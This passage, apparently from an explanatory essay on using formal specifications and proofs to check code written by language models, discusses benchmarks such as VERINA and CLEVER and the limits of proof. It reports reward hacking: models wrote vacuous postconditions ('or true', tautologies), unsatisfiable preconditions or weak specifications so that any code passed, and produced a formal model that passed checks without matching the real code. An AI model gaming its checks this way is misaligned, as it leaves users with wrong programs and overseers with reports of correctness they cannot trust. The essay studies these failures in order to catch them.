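With the verifier reward alone, the smallest model passed as often as the largest, but only about a fifth of its specifications were as strong as the reference. The models had learned to leave out anything difficult to prove. Some postconditions were always true, such as `-1.111 == -1.111` or a real condition followed by "or true". In another case, the code had to find a particular character in a grid, but the specification required only that the result be within a certain range of positions.

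Adding the strength reward lowered the pass rate but greatly improved the specifications. Even so, 45% of the largest model's specifications fell short of a reference that another language model had written, and the reference could itself be incomplete.

Li, Pandey and Chen found that a wrong answer spreads when it earns the reward on many tasks. A flaw in a fixed specification, like a missing test, usually affects one task. But a model that writes its own specifications can add "or true" to any of them, so that every program satisfies it.

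A precondition that no input satisfies would let any code pass, just as an empty postcondition does. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a mathematical example in which a model had to translate into Lean the deliberately false statement that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number. Since no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, the translated statement applied to nothing and could be proved.

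### Checking the specification

One way to check a specification is to try it on outputs known to be right or wrong. For [1, 3, 2, 5], a good median specification accepts 2.5 and rejects 2 and 3. The postcondition `m in xs` gets all three wrong. This check covers a limited number of examples, so it can miss gaps as ordinary tests do, but mistakes in the specification are easier to look for before training begins.

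*VERINA* (2025), a benchmark of 189 Lean tasks, scores code, specifications and proofs separately. OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks but good specifications for only 52.3%, according to a summary of *VERINA*. To score a specification, the benchmark tries to prove that it is right and falls back on tests when it can't, which happens most of the time according to a later audit.

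Another option is to prove that the new specification is equivalent to a trusted one. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 161 Lean problems that each require such a proof, then a program and a proof that it meets the trusted specification. The best systems tested completed only one problem.

Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, repeated the evaluation with newer agents. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 59 problems, but 80 of the 161 trusted specifications were arguably wrong. The benchmark's creators reviewed and accepted all of these findings. When the agents could use their own specifications, provided that these were reasonable readings of the task, Claude completed 96.2% of the problems that were possible. The agents judged which readings were reasonable, though the researchers inspected Claude's work.

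Fifteen of the faulty specifications used "and" where they needed "if … then". For the median, this would require that the list has odd length *and* the result is the middle item, which no program can satisfy for an even-length list. Other specifications were too weak. Claude proved programs correct against 34 of the faulty specifications, so a reward based on CLEVER would have accepted these programs, and Lean would have reported no error.

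Equivalence proofs have two other weaknesses. A specification fails if it is based on a different interpretation of an ambiguous description, even if both interpretations are sensible. This happened on 13 problems. A proof can also succeed when both specifications are useless, because two specifications that no program can meet count as equivalent in CLEVER. Sosso and colleagues suggest requiring an example program that meets each specification.

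People can also review specifications, but people wrote the ones in CLEVER, and half of those were faulty. Human work on specifications is slow. Yan and colleagues cite a project in which two computer scientists took about 220 hours to annotate 50 beginner-level programs, more than four hours per program. But one specification, like a set of written criteria, can be used to grade any number of attempts. Models can help find faults, as they did in the CLEVER audit, but Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of Verus specifications in which model judges missed a quarter of the failures.

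### What proofs reach

Verification used to be practical only for small, critical programs. The proof of seL4, the core of an operating system with about 8,700 lines of C, took some 20 person-years. The proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

Models have made proofs much easier to write. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports that GPT-5 solved 76.4% of 157 tasks adapted from VERINA in Dafny, but only 30.7% in Verus. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

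OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives more detail. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs and look for crashes. Software converted these tests into specifications, and Claude proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would cause a failure. The proofs were about 180 million lines long, and the work uncovered hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

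This is a major advance, but most of these proofs concern memory errors and crashes, and don't establish that a library gives the right answers. Program C, which returns 0 as the median of every list, could be proved never to crash. Converting existing tests works well for this property because "doesn't crash" means the same thing for every library, whereas "returns the median" needs its own specification.

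Specifications usually don't cover speed. Dafny requires proof that a program will finish, but by default it sets no limit on how long the program can take. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always restores the original. This guarantee is important, but a program that merely copied the file would also satisfy it. Someone still has to measure how small the compressed files are and how long compression takes.

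Programs also depend on networks, databases and other people's libraries, and a proof has to make assumptions about how these behave. The proof is often about a simplified model of the program. Tolmach and Klaus report that when researchers asked Claude for a formal description of one widely used system, it wrote one that was close to the textbook algorithm and passed every check but had little to do with the actual code.

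Ma and colleagues' work on real repositories shows that an agent can produce a valid proof and still write a failing patch. For each issue, their agent had to write both a patch for the project and a verified model of the required behaviour. Before training on this combined task, it fully verified the model in 76.1% of attempts, but only 59.6% of its patches passed the hidden tests, so at least 16.5% of attempts had a valid proof and a failing patch. Training raised the patch success rate to 72.5%. The proofs' contribution to that gain is unclear, because the reward also included the hidden tests and the researchers don't report a run with tests alone.

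Even if proofs become easier to produce, a model still needs to know what the user wants. In Twiss's missing-column test, a specification that defined the new column as `index_value` plus 1 would have ruled out GPT-5's row numbers. But Twiss's request, like most requests to a coding assistant, had no formal specification. A model that wrote its own could have defined the new column as the row number plus 1, then proved that its code met that definition.
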